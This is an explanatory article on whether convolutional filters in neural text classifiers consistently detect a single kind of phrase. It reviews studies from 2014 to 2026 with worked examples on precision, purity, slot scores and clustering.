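# Do convolutional filters in text classifiers detect the same kind of phrase across different inputs?

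## What is a filter in a text classifier, and what would make it a consistent detector?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A convolutional text classifier is a neural network that does this by scoring short runs of consecutive words, called n-grams (a 2-gram is two words long). It has a few hundred filters, or feature detectors, each of which is a small set of learned numbers. The network slides each filter along the text, computes a score at every position and keeps the highest one. It then weighs the highest scores from all the filters to choose a category.

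Researchers often name a filter after the phrases that score highest on it. If "very good", "really great" and "so funny" head the list, they call the filter a detector of intensified praise. They can then measure whether that name holds up across thousands of other texts. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2014 to 2020, when convolutional networks were a common choice for text classification. The question is still relevant now that these networks are less popular, because people who study much larger networks also name single learned parts after the inputs that activate them most.

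### From words to a category

The standard design comes from Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), which adapted a 2011 architecture by Collobert and colleagues. Kim's network has a single convolutional layer and processes a text in four steps.

The network first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. Words with similar uses have similar embeddings. Kim used word2vec embeddings, each 300 numbers long, which Mikolov and colleagues had trained on 100 billion words of Google News.

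Each filter then scores every window of $h$ consecutive words. Write $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ for the embeddings of the $h$ words that start at position $i$, laid end to end. The filter is a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ of the same length, plus one extra number $b$, the bias. Its output for the window, called its activation, is

$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

The dot product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ multiplies each weight by the embedding number in the same place and adds the products. The function $f$ is fixed in advance, and Kim used the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A filter of width three on 300-number embeddings therefore has 900 weights and one bias, and it applies the same 901 numbers at every position in every text.

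A text of $n$ words has $n-h+1$ windows, so each filter now has that many activations. Max-pooling keeps only the largest:

$$\hat{c} = \max(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_{n-h+1})$$

Max pooling discards the position of the highest-scoring window and the scores of all the others, so each filter produces one number whether the text has ten words or fifty.

Finally, a linear layer turns these numbers into a score for each category. With $m$ filters, the score of category $k$ is

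$$o_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} V_{kj}\,\hat{c}_j + a_k$$

where $V_{kj}$ is the weight that connects filter $j$ to category $k$ and $a_k$ is another bias. The softmax function, $p_k = e^{o_k} / \sum_l e^{o_l}$, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training sets the weights of the filters and the linear layer together. It runs labelled texts through the network, measures the error in the predicted category, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody chooses which kind of phrase a filter detects. Each filter ends up with a pattern that helped the network predict the right categories, and a person may not be able to describe that pattern.

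Kim's network had 300 filters, 100 each of widths three, four and five. It beat the best published results on four of seven benchmarks. On a set of about 10,700 sentences from film reviews, it classified 81.5% correctly, compared with 76.1% for a version that started from random embeddings. Kim measured accuracy but did not examine what individual filters responded to.

The kind of phrase a filter responds to depends on the embeddings as well as the filter's weights. A filter receives embeddings, not words, and swapping one word for another changes its score by at most the distance between their embeddings multiplied by the norm of the filter's weights for that position. Two words with nearly identical embeddings therefore get nearly identical scores. In word2vec, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. After Kim let training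 adjust the embeddings on a sentiment task, the nearest neighbours of "bad" became "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid".

A filter works on windows of shared word embeddings, so it keeps local word order, and what it learns about one phrase carries over to similar ones. This is the main reason to expect a filter to respond to a family of phrases. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (Goldberg, 2015) compares this design with two simpler ones. A network that averages the embeddings of a text's words loses their order, so it cannot distinguish "not good, actually quite bad" from "not bad, actually quite good". A network that stores a separate embedding for every pair of words keeps local order, but what it learns about "quite good" does not carry over to "very good".

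### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that the first happens to track how much a word intensifies and the second how favourable it is. (Real embeddings have no such tidy labels.) Let "the" and "was" be (0.1, 0), "film" (0, 0.2), "very" (1, 0), "good" (0, 1) and "bad" (0, −1). Take one filter of width two, with weights (2, 0) for the first word of the window, (0, 3) for the second, and a bias of −1. On the sentence "the film was very good" the filter gives:

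| Window | From first word | From second word | Bias | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| film was | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| was very | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| very good | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

The two middle columns hold the slot scores, which are each word's contribution to the total. Max-pooling keeps the highest total, 4. If the linear layer has no biases and has weights of 0.5 for "positive" and −0.5 for "negative", the category scores are 2 and −2, and softmax gives "positive" a probability of about 98%.

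This filter would be better described as detecting a favourable word, preferably after an intensifier. Its top phrase, "very good", might on its own suggest that the filter detects intensifiers. But "The film was good" has no intensifier, and its best window, "was good", still reaches 2.2 and gives "positive" a probability of 90%. "The film was very bad" does have an intensifier, but the filter's activation is zero because "bad" subtracts more than "very" adds. With zero activation, the linear layer splits the probability evenly.

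### The common view and the five claims inside it

*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) tests the usual account of these networks, in which each filter specialises in "a closely-related family of ngrams", such as "had no issues", "had zero issues" and "had no problems". On this account, max-pooling extracts the relevant ngrams, and the rest of the network uses them to classify the text.

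Writers have stated this view with varying confidence. Goldberg's primer says that "ideally" each dimension of the pooled output will specialise in one sort of predictor. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a review, states without qualification that each filter extracts a specific pattern of n-gram. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, still describes convolutional networks as a way to reveal local semantic patterns such as key phrases. None of the three gives a measurement of how often its description is true.

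To measure it, one has to say what would count as success. "This filter consistently detects intensifiers" can mean at least five things:

1. When the filter fires, the phrase is an intensifier phrase.
2. When an intensifier phrase occurs, the filter fires.
3. The filter responds to intensifier phrases and to no other kind.
4. It still responds to them on text from other sources, and a new network trained in the same way has a filter that does so too.
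5. The classifier uses the filter's activation as evidence about intensifiers.

A filter "fires" when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. The threshold is necessary because max-pooling passes on the filter's highest score even when the text contains nothing relevant.

The share of firings that are correct is the filter's precision, and the share of relevant cases on which it fires is its recall. An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a corpus has 1,000 sentences, that 200 of them contain an intensifier, and that the filter fires on 150 sentences, of which 90 contain one. Then:

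- precision is 90 / 150 = 60%
- recall is 90 / 200 = 45%

For comparison, a filter that fired on 150 sentences at random would have a precision of about 20%, the share of sentences with an intensifier, and a recall of about 15%. The invented filter's precision and recall are three times as high, but it is still wrong 40% of the time when it fires, and it misses more than half of the intensifiers.

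Changing the threshold changes both precision and recall. If we raise it until the filter fires on only 20 of the 1,000 sentences, perhaps 19 of those will contain an intensifier, which gives 95% precision and 9.5% recall. A researcher who names a filter from a short list of top-activating examples is in roughly this position. The examples can all contain the same kind of phrase and still be poor evidence of how the filter behaves on the other 980 sentences.

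Counting sentences that contain an intensifier can overstate a filter's consistency, because the filter's highest-scoring window may lie elsewhere in the sentence. A stricter test is whether the window that fired contains the intensifier. Jacovi and colleagues use a form of precision they call purity, which is the share of activations above a filter's threshold that come from texts where the network predicts the category the filter favours. A filter can have high purity for the category "positive" while firing on praise, thanks and the names of popular actors, so purity shows that a filter's firing is informative about the category but not what kind of phrase caused it.

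Precision also does not show whether a filter detects a single kind of phrase. In the invented example, 60 firings have no intensifier. If those 60 have nothing in common, the filter is a noisy detector of one kind of phrase. If 55 of them are phrases about prices, the filter detects two kinds, and the name "intensifier detector" covers only one. Consistency also depends on how broad the label is. Almost any filter in a sentiment classifier would pass under the label "opinionated phrase", and hardly any would pass under "adverb of degree followed by a word for funny", so a finding about consistency is more informative when the label is narrow.

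The fourth claim covers both text from another source and retraining. On text from another source, the filter's weights are the same but the windows are different. A filter trained on film reviews may separate praise from everything else there, yet respond to something unrelated in legal documents, where the phrases that used to activate it are rare. Retraining starts from new random weights, and Goldberg warns in his primer that different starting points may lead to different results. The order of the filters is also arbitrary, so filter 17 in one network has no special relation to filter 17 in the next. Checking whether a detector reappears therefore requires first searching the second network for its closest match.

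A filter affects the predicted category only through its pooled activation, which is multiplied by the filter's weights in the linear layer. A filter could detect intensifiers perfectly but have such similar weights for every category that removing it would change no predictions. Several filters can also provide the same evidence. Kim trained the network with dropout, which sets a random half of the pooled activations to zero at each training step so that the network does not learn to depend on any one of them. Some duplication is therefore likely, and removing a single filter may do little harm even when the kind of phrase it detects matters a great deal.

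### Convolutional classifiers today

Transformers, networks that represent each word using the other words in the text, have replaced convolutional networks in most leading text classifiers. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a survey since extended to methods up to May 2026, compared published results on shared test sets. On film-review sentences, a convolutional network scored 77.75% and BERT, an early transformer from 2018, scored 86.61%. (Kim's 81.5% comes from cross-validation on the same sentences, so it isn't comparable.) A much older method, a linear classifier on counts of one- to three-word phrases, scored 77.35%, almost as high as the convolutional network. On an easier task, sorting news stories into eight topics, the convolutional network was closer to BERT, with 95.71% against 98.03%.

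Large language models have not entirely replaced other text classifiers. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that fine-tuned models from the BERT family matched and often beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency.

Convolutional networks are still used as baselines and as specialised tools that need little compute. *GCUL* (2026), a study of ambiguity in emotion classification, includes one with 300 filters among its baselines. *Towards Intelligent Legal Document Analysis* (2026) proposes one with Kim's filter widths of three, four and five for sorting case law, and reports that each pass through the training data takes about 27 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Small networks also still occasionally outperform larger models. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (Siino,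 Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024) cites single-layer convolutional networks from Siino's earlier work that beat transformers on a 2021 task of profiling authors from their writing.

Some researchers choose convolutional networks because they expect to be able to interpret the filters. In *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict which posts on the Chinese platform Weibo the censors would remove. They labelled each filter by hand from its top phrases, and several labels matched topics known to trigger censorship, such as "profiting from national disasters". Their method assumes some version of the common view, since a label based on a few top phrases is useful only if it also describes the other phrases that make the filter fire.

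Kim's design is simple enough to be a clear test case for that assumption. Each filter's activation depends only on the three to five words in its window. A researcher can score every window in a corpus, divide each score exactly among the words, and read from the linear layer how much the filter counts towards each category. Ayers and colleagues built their filters on BERT embeddings, which carry information from the surrounding text, so the same phrase can get different scores in two posts. This makes their filters harder to interpret, and they acknowledge that nobody can confirm whether the embedding encodes the same context a human reader brings to the phrase.

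## Where did the idea that filters detect kinds of phrase come from?

The idea came to text classification from image recognition, along with convolutional networks. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* cites the networks' earlier success at recognising objects, such as a cat or a bicycle, wherever they appear in a picture. By analogy, a filter that slides over a sentence should find its kind of phrase wherever the phrase appears.

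Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) stated this idea as fact in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*. In their definition of convolution, which comes before any experiment, they described a filter's trained weights as a "linguistic feature detector" for one class of n-grams. The evidence they and others then offered was mostly heatmaps, which show a network's internal numbers as colours, and lists of the highest-scoring inputs.

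### Sorting inputs by activation

To make such a list, a researcher runs one unit over a large collection of inputs, sorts the inputs by activation and looks at the top few. Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, did this with a network that finds objects in photographs. They computed each unit's activations on about 10 million image regions and displayed the 16 highest-scoring regions for six of the 256 units in one layer. One unit responded to people, another to text, another to red blobs, and another to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They did not average the images because they wanted to see such mixtures, so the method could reveal a unit with two meanings if both appeared among its top examples.

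Kalchbrenner and colleagues applied the same procedure to text. They trained a network with two convolutional layers to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It reached 86.8% accuracy, against 83.1% for the best classifier in their comparison that used only counts of words and word pairs. The first layer had 288 detectors, each seven words wide. For each detector, they ranked every 7-gram in the 2,693 sentences of the validation and test sets, and they printed the top five for four detectors. They labelled these four as detectors for positive sentiment, negative sentiment, "not", and "too", a word that strengthens sentiment. They also reported detectors for "all", "or", "with ... that" and "as ... as", but did not print the top 7-grams for these.

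All five phrases printed for the "not" detector contain a negation, and all five for the "too" detector contain "too". But the "too" phrases are also all complaints, such as "too slow, too long and too", so the label "criticism" fits them equally well. One phrase, "too dull and pretentious to be", is in the top five for both the "too" detector and the negative one. Choosing between the labels would require the "too" detector's scores for criticism without the word ("so stupid") and for the word without criticism ("the children laughed too").

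These detectors are also much simpler than the filters in Kim's network. Each one reads only one of the 48 numbers in a word's embedding, so six sets of filters make 288 detectors (6 × 48). A detector has seven weights, one for each position in the window, whereas a three-word filter in Kim's network has 900. One of these detectors can respond to "not" only if training has given negation words unusual values for that one number. The lists therefore reflect the embeddings as much as the filters, and they are only indirect evidence about filters that read whole embeddings.

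### Phrases the network had never seen

Johnson and Zhang (2014), in *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, used no word embeddings. Their network has a vocabulary of 30,000 words, and each filter has a separate weight for every word in each of three positions, 90,000 weights in all. This design doesn't make "good" and "great" similar in advance, so a filter that scores them alike learned to do so from the training texts.

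They trained the network on 25,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. It misclassified 7.64% of the test reviews, compared with 8.71% for a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) that used one- to three-word phrases. To explain the difference, they looked at what each model relied on. Of the 100 phrases that the linear classifier weighted most heavily, only four were three words long. They then took ten of the convolutional network's 1,000 filters, the five with the highest weights for each category, and listed some of the three-word phrases that strongly activated each filter.

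Some of these lists fit the idea of one filter for one kind of phrase. The examples for one positive filter are "highly recommend it" and "highly recommended!". Others are more mixed:

- The filter with the highest weight for the negative category has "completely useless" and "return policy".
- One positive filter has "very pleased!", "super easy to" and "i am pleased".
- Another positive filter has "am extremely satisfied" and "is super fast".

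The phrases in each list indicate the same category, but an expression of satisfaction and a remark about speed are different kinds of phrase. Johnson and Zhang concluded only that phrases the network represents similarly tend to have a similar relation to the target category. They did not claim that each filter has its own meaning.

Johnson and Zhang also listed phrases from the test set, such as "is abysmally bad", "am entirely satisfied" and "best concept ever", that had never appeared in the training data yet strongly activated heavily weighted filters. This is good evidence that a filter can respond to a family of phrases and not just to ones it has memorised. However, they said they showed only a small part of these phrases, those that fit certain patterns.

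The list of unseen phrases is full of intensifying adverbs. Johnson and Zhang suggest that the network learned during training that "am X satisfied" indicates a positive review for any X that isn't negative. A filter's score is a sum over positions, so "am" in the first position and "satisfied" in the third can produce a high total whatever word is between them. If so, the adverb matters least of the three words, and its presence in the list doesn't show that the filters detect intensifiers. Johnson and Zhang did not report how much each word contributed to the scores, so their lists cannot confirm this explanation.

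### Politeness strategies

The next study could compare its filters with an existing list of phrase types. The list came from *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil et al., 2013), which collected requests that users of Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote to one another, and had people rate how polite each one was. Its classifier used single words and 20 hand-designed features, most of which stand for strategies that linguists associate with politeness, such as thanking, apologising and hedging.

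Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, trained a network like Kim's on the same data, without giving it any information about strategies. It had 225 filters, 75 each of widths three, four and five. They recorded which filters each Wikipedia request activated most, grouped the requests by filter and read the most frequent requests in each group.

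Several groups matched strategies on the existing list. One contained deference ("nice work so far on your rewrite"), and others contained greetings and direct questions. The gratitude group was narrower than the hand-written feature and contained requests with "thanks for". Other groups matched nothing on the list. One had indefinite pronouns ("am i missing something here?"), one had runs of question marks ("now???") and one had ellipses. Aubakirova and Bansal treated the last two as a single new strategy, punctuation.

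One filter was highly active on "would you" and "do you mind", and also on requests that begin with "can" and end with "please". The hand-built classifier treats these as two separate types. On a politeness scale where an average request scores zero, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that requests with "could you" or "would you" averaged 0.47, while those with "can you" or "will you" averaged 0.09. Aubakirova and Bansal presumed that adding "please" gives "can" a similar effect to "would".

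That may be true of the requests, but the filter cannot be detecting it. One of their examples is "can this be reported to london grid, please?". "Can" to "please" spans eight words and the widest filter covers five, so no single window contains both, and the filter must have responded to something shorter. Their examples are whole requests, so a reader cannot see which words produced the activation.

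Aubakirova and Bansal went further than the other early studies by testing whether their discoveries were useful. They added indefinite pronouns and punctuation as features to the hand-built classifier and measured its accuracy again.

| Classifier | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Single words only | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| Single words and hand-written features | 82.6% | 65.2% |
| The same, with the revised features | 83.8% | 65.7% |
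| Convolutional network | 85.8% | 66.4% |

On Wikipedia, the revision closed 1.2 points of a 3.2-point gap. But in the same step, Aubakirova and Bansal also removed the five existing features for first- and second-person pronouns, because these had weaker activations than the new pronoun feature. They attribute about half of the gain to this removal and half to the two new features. The features that the filters suggested therefore account for about 0.6 points, or roughly a fifth of the gap. The polite and impolite classes from Wikipedia contain only 2,178 requests, so the full 1.2 points would be about 26 requests even if all of them were in the test set.

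Another reason for removing the old features is doubtful. Aubakirova and Bansal reported that 39% of requests with indefinite pronouns fall in the "top quartile", against 30% for the best of the old pronoun features. They also put 62% of requests with the punctuation feature there, although the average politeness of those requests is −0.71. In the original study, the top quartile is the most polite quarter of requests, and it contains only 9% of the requests with a feature that averages −0.43. The new percentages may count the least polite quarter, in which case the 39% and 30% figures aren't comparable.

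The test shows that the top examples pointed to phrases with some information about politeness, but it doesn't measure how reliably the filters detect those phrases. A feature for indefinite pronouns would improve the classifier by the same amount even if the filter that suggested it missed most indefinite pronouns or also fired on many unrelated phrases.

### Heatmaps and intensifiers

Aubakirova and Bansal also drew heatmaps of saliency, which measures how much the network's score for a category would change if a word's embedding changed slightly. In one request, "why would you" had the highest saliency, and "somebody" also had a relatively large effect. Saliency applies to the network as a whole, so it can show that a word matters without showing which filters respond to it.

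Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, criticised this method for ignoring the structure of the network and plotted the filters' activations instead. They showed each word as a row of 100 coloured cells, one per filter, and each sentence as a row of the filters' highest activations. They trained the network on film reviews with several grades of sentiment and compared sentences with and without intensified wording. In two sets of examples, the sentences with the stronger term had higher values, and the network's prediction changed from "positive" to "very positive". They concluded that the network captures intensity.

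The result is sometimes relevant to whole networks, but it cannot show that any single filter detects intensifiers. Koupaee and Wang's filters were one word wide, so no filter receives "really" and "good" together or can detect that one intensifies the other. The network cannot use word order either. It correctly classified "It isn't great" as negative, but failed to classify "Isn't it great?" as positive. Koupaee and Wang also described a pattern over all 100 filters. They did not identify a filter that responds to intensifiers in general, or check whether the same filters changed in both sets of examples.

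Max-pooling creates a further problem for comparisons in which one sentence has an extra word. Suppose that a filter one word wide has activations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 on the three words of "film was good". Adding "really" adds a fourth activation, which raises the maximum if it is above 0.9 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Any other added word, even "Tuesday", would also either raise the pooled activation or leave it unchanged. The same holds when Koupaee and Wang join two negative clauses ("too slowly" and "occasionally annoying") and find higher values for the combination. Replacing a word with a stronger one, such as "bad" with "terrible", avoids this problem. Testing the effect of added words would require a comparison with neutral words.

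Koupaee and Wang did make one measurement over a whole test set, averaging the activations by part of speech. Adjectives and adverbs had the highest averages in sentiment classification, while pronouns had the highest when the task was to separate opinions from plot descriptions. A ranking by saliency gave nearly the same order. This is better evidence than a few selected sentences, but it again combines all the filters, and "adverb" is a much broader label than "intensifier". Their analysis of errors suggests another reason for caution. The network classified "A very average science fiction film" as positive mainly because of the word "science", whose embedding was close to those of words that make a sentence positive.

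### What a list of top examples leaves out

The highest-scoring phrases cover a small part of a filter's range of activations. A list of five 7-grams from 2,693 sentences does not show how the filter responds to the rest, yet max-pooling passes on one activation for every sentence, and most of these are far below the highest. A filter could respond to negation at the top of its range and to something else lower down, and the classifier would use both. Jacovi and colleagues later objected on these grounds that the top n-grams describe a filter incompletely. The list also depends on which texts the researcher sorts, since it cannot include a phrase that never occurs in them.

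Top examples also give no information about recall, which can be very low even when every phrase on the list fits the label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the consequence with an invented unit that activates on pets. They show it six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat. Four possible labels for the unit then perform as follows, in the terms used here for filters:

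| Label | Precision: active pictures that fit the label | Recall: pictures fitting the label that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% |
| cat | 33% | 100% |
| pet | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% |

(Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names, because they treat the unit's activity as what a label has to predict.) Someone who looks only at the active pictures can rule out "dog" and "cat" but has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal". The pictures of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo would show which label fits, but a list of top examples omits them. For the same reason, someone who sees only the top phrases of the "too" detector cannot rule out the label "criticism".

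Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a general test. They took the correct label for a unit, made it too narrow or too broad, and checked whether each of 18 scoring methods gave the altered label a lower score. Only five methods did so reliably. The methods that failed included judging a label only by the inputs that strongly activate the unit, which they describe as perhaps the most common method.

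Finally, these studies show only some of their filters. Kalchbrenner and colleagues printed lists for four detectors out of 288, and Aubakirova and Bansal described about ten groups from a network of 225 filters. Filters with an obvious theme are more likely to be published, so we can't tell from these examples what share of a network's filters have a theme. Johnson and Zhang chose their ten filters by a fixed rule, the highest weights in the linear layer, rather than picking those with the clearest themes, but these ten are still unlikely to be typical of the other 990.

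Researchers have kept using top examples partly because checking a label against a whole dataset is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that paying raters to check one label for one unit of an image network against every picture in a dataset would cost about $600. They cut the cost by a factor of about 150 by choosing more informative pictures and combining the raters' answers better.

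The method is also used on much larger networks. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its results with two existing ways of describing the features of language models, and both start from highly activating text. One of them samples 15 inputs from a feature's 1,000 highest activations, which gives more variety than a list of the top five but still leaves out the lower part of the range. Some recent work adds contrasting examples. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image features, includes a prompt with both high-activating and low-activating pictures, and the model writing the description has to identify the property that separates them. If the low-activating pictures included a bear, "animal" would no longer be an acceptable label for the pet unit.

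## Does one filter detect one kind of phrase or several?

Jacovi and colleagues concluded that a single filter often detects several distinct kinds of phrase. They collected every phrase that scored above a threshold and split each phrase's score among its words, whereas earlier studies labeled a filter based on its few highest-scoring phrases.

They trained single-layer networks on three sets of reviews, each sorted into positive and negative:

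| Dataset | Texts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MR | sentences and snippets from film reviews | about 10,000 |
| Elec | Amazon reviews of electronics | 200,000 for training, 25,000 for testing |
| Yelp | reviews of businesses | 560,000 for training, 38,000 for testing |

The networks were small, with 10 or 50 filters per layer, each two, three or four words wide. The embeddings came from GloVe, a published set similar to word2vec, and had 50 numbers per word, so a three-word filter had 150 weights, compared with 900 in Kim's network. With so few filters, each may have to detect more kinds of phrase than it would in a larger network.

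### Deliberate and accidental phrases

Jacovi and colleagues use a network of ten filters and a short customer review to illustrate why a filter needs a threshold. The review says the purchase "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Six of the filters count towards the negative category, but each still had to return its highest-scoring window. One returned "good protection", which scored 2.11, and another returned "fits perfectly", which scored 2.10. Three of the four positive filters returned phrases that scored between 4.1 and 5.8.

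Jacovi and colleagues call a phrase deliberate if it survives max-pooling because the filter scored it highly, and accidental if it survives only because every other window scored even lower. To separate the two, they set a threshold for each filter. They first assign the filter a category, the one for which its weight in the linear layer is highest. They then run the network over a set of texts and compute the filter's purity. For filter $j$ at threshold $t$, this is

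$$\text{purity}(j,t) = \frac{\text{number of texts with } \hat{c}_j \ge t \text{ and predicted category } k_j}{\text{number of texts with } \hat{c}_j \ge t}$$

where $\hat{c}_j$ is the pooled activation and $k_j$ is the filter's category. The filter's threshold is the lowest $t$ at which purity reaches a chosen level, which they set at 0.75.

Suppose a positive filter has pooled activations of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on six texts, and the network predicts positive, positive, negative, positive, negative and negative. At a threshold of 4, two of the three remaining texts are predicted positive, so purity is 67%. At 3, purity is three out of four, or 75%. It falls to 60% at 2 and 50% at 1. The threshold is therefore 3, and the activations of 2 and 1 count as accidental.

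To check that the accidental activations are unnecessary, Jacovi and colleagues set every pooled activation below its filter's threshold to zero and measured accuracy again. On the film-review sentences, this removed roughly 44% of the pooled activations, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on the electronics reviews were similar. One filter lost 99.99% of its activations, so it had almost never been informative about the category.

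This supports describing a filter by its stronger responses. However, the experiment measured accuracy over a whole dataset. Some predictions may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, cancelling each other out. Jacovi and colleagues don't report how many predictions changed.

A purity of 0.75 is also a modest requirement. When the network predicts each category about half the time, a filter that fires on every text has a purity of about 0.5. At 0.75, one firing in four still comes from a text that the network put in the other category. The measure is also partly circular, because the filter's activation helps produce the prediction. A filter with a large weight in the linear layer can raise its own purity by pushing predictions toward its category, even when that category is wrong.

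Jacovi and colleagues note that the right level of purity depends on the network and the data. The more filters a network has, the less each filter's category agrees with the final prediction, so the same purity requirement discards more activations. Ayers and colleagues suggest a different threshold. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no version of a filter can use its median pooled activation, which by definition makes the filter fire on about half of all texts. The threshold determines which phrases someone has to explain when naming the filter, so researchers who use different thresholds could reach different conclusions about the same filter.

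### Each word's share of the score

A filter's score for a window is the sum of its words' slot scores. If $\mathbf{w}^{(i)}$ is the part of the filter's weights that lines up with position $i$ of the window and $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of the word there, then

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{1:h} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathbf{w}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i$$

Jacovi and colleagues leave out the bias, which would add the same number to every window's score and so would not change which phrases a filter ranks highest.

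This sum makes it easy to find the phrase that would score highest of all. A researcher finds the word with the highest slot score in each position and puts these words together, without having to try every combination. Jacovi and colleagues compared the result with the highest-scoring phrase that occurs in real text. For one filter trained on electronics reviews, the slot scores were:

| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
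|---|---|---|---|---|
| still working perfect | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.62 | 6.42 |
| works as good | 1.91 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| still holding strong | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 5.37 |
| saves delight invaluable (best possible) | 2.52 | 2.29 | 4.19 | 9.00 |

On average across that network's filters, the best natural phrase scored 30% lower than the best possible word combination. Another filter's best natural phrase, "poorly designed junk", scored 7.31, while its best possible combination, "poorly displaying landfill", scored 10.28. The top natural phrases almost never scored high in every slot.

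Jacovi and colleagues considered two explanations for this gap. A filter might detect several kinds of phrase, each relying on different slots, or some slots might rule words out. They found evidence for both, but some gap would exist without either. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word combinations, and a very large collection of reviews contains only a tiny fraction of them. The filter's highest score over all combinations can't be lower than its highest score over those people have written, and it will usually be a good deal higher.

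Many of the words with the highest slot scores are also there by accident. In the filter above, the best words for the third slot include "perfect" and "pleasant", but also "cm" (3.61), "england" (3.09) and "daily" (3.04). By the same arithmetic, "still working england" would score 5.89, higher than "still working great" at 5.45. Training corrects a filter only through the windows that max-pooling selects. Jacovi and colleagues explain that a word which rarely appears beside other high-scoring words will rarely be in a selected window, so its slot score has no consequences and is "essentially random". They suggest that someone could cause a misclassification by inserting a few odd phrases containing such words into a text, but they did not test this.

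### Inputs built to maximise a unit

Artificial inputs are harder to construct for a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. A word's effect depends on those before it, so one can't simply pick the best word for each slot. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, instead started from a random five-word input and changed it in small steps that raised one unit's activation, while a mathematical constraint pushed the input towards real words. For 160 randomly chosen units, the artificial phrases produced higher activations on average than the best five-word phrases in the training text.

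Poerner and colleagues examined a unit that helps the network predict the word "race". The natural phrase that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The artificial phrase, which contained "horseback" and a misspelling of "motorcycles", reached 13.32. They concluded that the unit responds to both horse racing and motorbike racing, and that searching real text had revealed only horse racing. Real phrases seldom mention both, so a list with a single top phrase would miss one of the two kinds.

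The evidence from the filters above is a reason to be careful with this conclusion. A word can have a high score merely because nothing in training lowered it, and an artificial phrase is likely to contain such words. Testing whether motorbikes activate the "race" unit in practice would require measuring its activation on real sentences about motorbike racing, which Poerner and colleagues do not report.

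*Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied a related method to convolutional networks with three or four layers that classified film reviews and news stories. The artificial inputs were lists of numbers that matched no actual word, so Yuan and colleagues looked up the nearest words in the vocabulary. To make the results easier to read, they also pushed the lists at different positions in the window to be similar, then averaged them. This produces a single theme by design, and would obscure a filter that responds to "go" in one slot and "wrong" in the next. They also studied all the filters at one position of the text together, so their results don't show whether one filter has one meaning.

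### Two kinds of phrase in one filter

To find out whether a filter detects several kinds of phrase, Jacovi and colleagues took all the phrases above its threshold and grouped them by their slot scores. They used mean shift clustering, which moves each point towards the densest region nearby until the points settle into groups, so they didn't have to choose the number of groups in advance.

They print the result for one three-word filter trained on Yelp reviews. Its phrases fell into two clusters, with 83% and 17% of the total. Most phrases in the larger cluster consist of a short function word, an intensifying adverb and a positive word. The smaller one contains phrases that begin with "go wrong" or something similar. Some of the top phrases were:

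| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | praise |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | praise |
| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | praise |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | "go wrong" |
| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 | "go wrong" |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | "go wrong" |

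The filter gives "am so grateful" and "go wrong bringing" almost the same total score, 9.93 for one and 9.90 for the other. The positive word in the third slot contributes most to the score of "am so grateful", while the first two words contribute over 80% of the score of "go wrong bringing". After max-pooling, the linear layer receives only the total from this filter, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of phrase.

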